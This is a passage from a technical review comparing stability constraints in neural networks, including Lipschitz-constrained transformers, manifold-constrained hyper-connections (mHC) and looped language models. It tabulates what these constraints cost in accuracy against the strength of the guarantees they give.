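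| Weight cap | Proved Lipschitz constant | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |
| None, ordinary architecture | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |

The constrained model matched the baseline only with a proved constant of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much data. This bound is too large to be useful, because it permits an input change of 10⁻⁷, about the size of a rounding error in single precision, to change the output by 10²⁵⁷.

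The true constant is probably much smaller than the bound. At a cap of 16, the two matrices of a feed-forward block can together stretch a change by a factor of about 227, and the bound assumes that this happens in every block at once. Attention raises the bound further because the calculation has to assume the largest possible internal values. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. This suggests that the network operates far from the worst case, although it doesn't measure the network's sensitivity.

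By comparison, the model with a constant of 10 has a useful bound, but it lost 18 points of accuracy. Some of this loss may come from the scale of its output scores, which Newhouse and colleagues chose by trial and error. Béthune and colleagues found that in image classifiers, an unsuitable scale can look like a lack of expressiveness.

The weight caps also let the modified architecture train stably without normalisation layers. Without the caps, it diverged. The baseline trains stably with normalisation, so the caps are an alternative to normalisation rather than a clear improvement.

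In smaller experiments, the constraint did not seem to worsen performance. A transformer with 2 million parameters and a Lipschitz constant below 2 reached a loss of 1.29 on Shakespeare's text, while an unconstrained baseline reached 1.47. But the baseline used a different optimiser, and Newhouse and colleagues warn that the baseline's settings may not have been tuned carefully.

The choice of optimiser can greatly affect the proved constant, even when accuracy is about the same. On CIFAR-10, two small feed-forward networks both reached about 45% accuracy, one with a proved constant of 15.2 and the other with 7,618.8. The first used Muon, an optimiser whose updates have a known maximum size, together with a cap on the weights. The second used AdamW, a common variant of Adam, with ordinary weight decay. A large constant can therefore be a side effect of training rather than a requirement of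 the task.

### Hyper-connections that cannot amplify

Other constraints cover only the path that carries the old state from layer to layer. In an ordinary residual network, this path leaves the state unchanged. *Hyper-connections* keep several parallel copies of the state, called streams, and mix them with a trained matrix H:

X ← HX + pF(qX).

Here q combines the streams into one input for the layer F, and p distributes the layer's result among the streams. Without limits on H, repeated mixing can amplify the streams. For example, 60 steps that each amplify a signal by 14% multiply it by about 2,600. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) measured a combined gain of nearly 3,000 in a language model with 27 billion parameters. The model's training loss also jumped unexpectedly around step 12,000.

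Their remedy, *manifold-constrained hyper-connections* (mHC), makes H *doubly stochastic*, which means that its entries are non-negative and each row and column sums to 1.

Mixing the streams with a doubly stochastic matrix cannot increase their total length, because such a matrix is a weighted average of permutation matrices. Each permutation only reorders the streams, so it preserves their total length, and an average of vectors of equal length is at most that long. Products of doubly stochastic matrices are also doubly stochastic, so the same holds over any number of layers.

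The proof covers H but not F, so it bounds neither the state nor the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. In practice, H is only approximately doubly stochastic, because the program alternately rescales H's columns and rows to sum to 1 and stops after 20 rounds. The largest combined gain that Xie and colleagues measured was about 1.6.

The table shows the three designs' average scores across eight benchmarks and their separate scores on three of them, which test reasoning, mathematics and general knowledge.

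| 27-billion-parameter model | BBH | MATH | MMLU | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residual connections | 43.8 | 22.0 | 59.0 | 53.1 |
| Hyper-connections | 48.9 | 26.4 | 63.0 | 56.7 |
| mHC | 51.0 | 26.0 | 63.4 | 57.6 |

Most of the improvement over the ordinary network came from the extra streams. The comparison relevant to the constraint is between the last two rows, where the average rose by only 0.9 points. This difference may not come from the constraint alone, because mHC also computes its mixing weights differently and makes p and q non-negative. Chance may also contribute, since each model has only one score. The evidence for better stability is stronger, since the gain fell from nearly 3,000 to 1.6 and the jump in the loss disappeared.

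mHC with four streams increased training time by 6.7% when run with special programs that Xie and colleagues wrote to reduce memory traffic. In the original hyper-connections, maintaining the streams requires about ten times as many memory reads per layer as an ordinary residual connection. DeepSeek, where Xie and colleagues work, has since adopted the constraint in its V4 models (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026).

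Enforcing the constraint exactly can require more computation. One variant builds H as a weighted average of all permutation matrices, and their number grows from 24 for four streams to 40,320 for eight. *TBP-mHC* (Lyubinin, 2026) instead constructs every doubly stochastic H exactly from (n − 1)² free parameters, or nine for four streams, and reports competitive results in language-model training.

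Doubly stochastic mixing can average streams but not subtract one from another, and averaging shrinks the differences between them. If the mixing matrix H is [[0.9, 0.1], [0.1, 0.9]], each step multiplies the difference between two streams by 0.8, so after 60 steps only about a millionth of it remains. The layers keep adding new differences, so the streams needn't become identical. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) still treats the restriction to averaging as a bottleneck and proposes a different constraint.

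### Looped language models

A *looped language model* runs the same block of layers several times before making a prediction, so it is an iterated network. Looping adds computation without adding parameters, but the state can grow without bound if each pass amplifies it.

*Parcae* (2026) prevents such explosions by limiting the norm of the injection parameters, which combine the state with the input at each pass. The resulting model outperformed earlier looped models and ordinary transformers with the same data and number of parameters, and matched the quality of models up to twice its size. But a looped model does more computation per parameter (running a block eight times takes about eight times as much as running it once), so the comparison with ordinary transformers doesn't show that looping reduces computation.

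Limiting the injection doesn't make the whole loop a contraction, because the layers are still unconstrained. Similarly, a leak keeps a state bounded, but the state can still have two stable fixed points.

In *Parcae*, the benefit of extra loops after training shrinks exponentially towards a limit. A state that converges geometrically would produce this pattern, but the pattern alone doesn't prove that the state converges.

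In other looped models, accuracy often peaks after a certain number of loops and then collapses, according to Yang, Han and colleagues (2026). *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* adds a penalty on the spectral radius of the loop's derivative to push the state towards stable fixed points. On mathematical problems, this greatly reduced the collapse and raised peak accuracy. But a penalty doesn't guarantee stability, and even a spectral radius below 1 at a fixed point guarantees convergence only from nearby states.

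Another option is to control only the starting weights. *Loop-μP* (2026) finds that a model with N loops keeps its state at a moderate size at the start of training if each layer's contribution is multiplied by 1/N. The factor is this small because repeated passes through the same layers tend to change the state in the same direction. In a stack of different layers, the contributions are independent and partly cancel, as in the √n rule for rounding errors, so the factor only needs to shrink like one over the square root of the depth. This scaling needs almost no extra computation, but it guarantees nothing once training changes the weights.

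### Why the published results disagree

Some of these papers report that stability doesn't reduce accuracy or even improves it, while others describe a trade-off. Yang and colleagues find a trade-off between stability and effectiveness in existing looped models. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) concludes that Lipschitz image classifiers lack the capacity to learn large margins.

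Much of the disagreement comes from how much of the network each constraint covers. mHC and Parcae restrict how the old state passes through the network but leave the layers themselves free. This prevents a failure that would otherwise disrupt training, but it guarantees relatively little. LipNeXt and the transformer with a Lipschitz constant of 10 restrict every layer, which gives a much stronger guarantee but limits what the layers can compute. mHC's good results are therefore not evidence that a whole language model could have a small Lipschitz constant and lose little accuracy.

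The effect of the constraints also depends on the task. The same restrictions on an LSTM did not hurt its performance on chorales, but they raised its loss on text by an average of half a bit per character. That is a large increase, and it occurred on the task where the unrestricted LSTM had its biggest lead over the plain network.

Larger networks can reduce the accuracy lost to the constraints, depending on whether they grow in width or depth. On 400 ImageNet classes, Hu and colleagues increased LipNeXt's width from 1,024 to 4,096, which raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. These gains show that such networks don't have a fixed, low capacity, although the wider network has about 16 times as many parameters. Doubling the depth from 64 to 128 layers, at a width of 2,048, raised clean accuracy by only 0.5 points and slightly lowered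 certified accuracy.

Greater depth worsens the proved bound for transformers with an enforced constant, unless the weight cap is 1. With hyper-connections, depth makes the constraint more useful, because an unconstrained network has more steps in which to amplify a signal. In both cases, results from small networks are therefore a poor guide to larger ones.

Extra compute can hide some of the accuracy lost to the constraints. mHC took 6.7% longer to train than the ordinary 27-billion-parameter model, which might have narrowed the gap if it had trained for the same amount of time. LipNeXt's orthogonal matrices add fairly little compute, since each update needs at most five extra matrix multiplications. Its 2-billion-parameter version took 17.8 minutes per pass through ImageNet on eight H100 processors, compared with 10.5 minutes for an earlier Lipschitz network with 86 million parameters.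 But it needed more than 20 times as many parameters to raise clean accuracy from 49.3% to 57.0%.

### The measured costs side by side

| Constraint | Task | With it | Without it | Strength of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent network, norm of W below 1 | Next word, perplexity | 143.5 | 146.7 | Contraction for all states and inputs |
| LSTM, row limits | Next word, perplexity | 113.2 | 95.7 | Contraction, if the inputs are bounded |
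| LSTM, row limits | Next character, bits | 1.9 | 1.4 | Contraction, if the inputs are bounded |
| LipNeXt, orthogonal layers | CIFAR-10 with generated images | 92.7% | No matched figure | Class fixed within 36/255, for 81.7% of images |
| LipNeXt, orthogonal layers | ImageNet | 57.0% | No matched figure | Class fixed within 36/255, for 41.2% of images |
| Gershgorin limits | Fitting ½ sin(x) | A straight line | No matched figure | Chosen Lipschitz constant, for all weights |
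| Transformer, weight cap 1 | Next token | 21.2% | 39.4% | Lipschitz constant of 10 |
| Transformer, weight cap 16 | Next token | 39.5%, with four times the data | 39.4% | Lipschitz constant of 10²⁶⁴, which is useless in practice |
| mHC | Average of eight benchmarks | 57.6 | 56.7 | Mixing barely amplifies; layers unrestricted |
| *Parcae*, limited injection | Language modelling | Matches models up to twice its size | Lower, at equal data and parameters | Limits the injection; no proof that the state settles |
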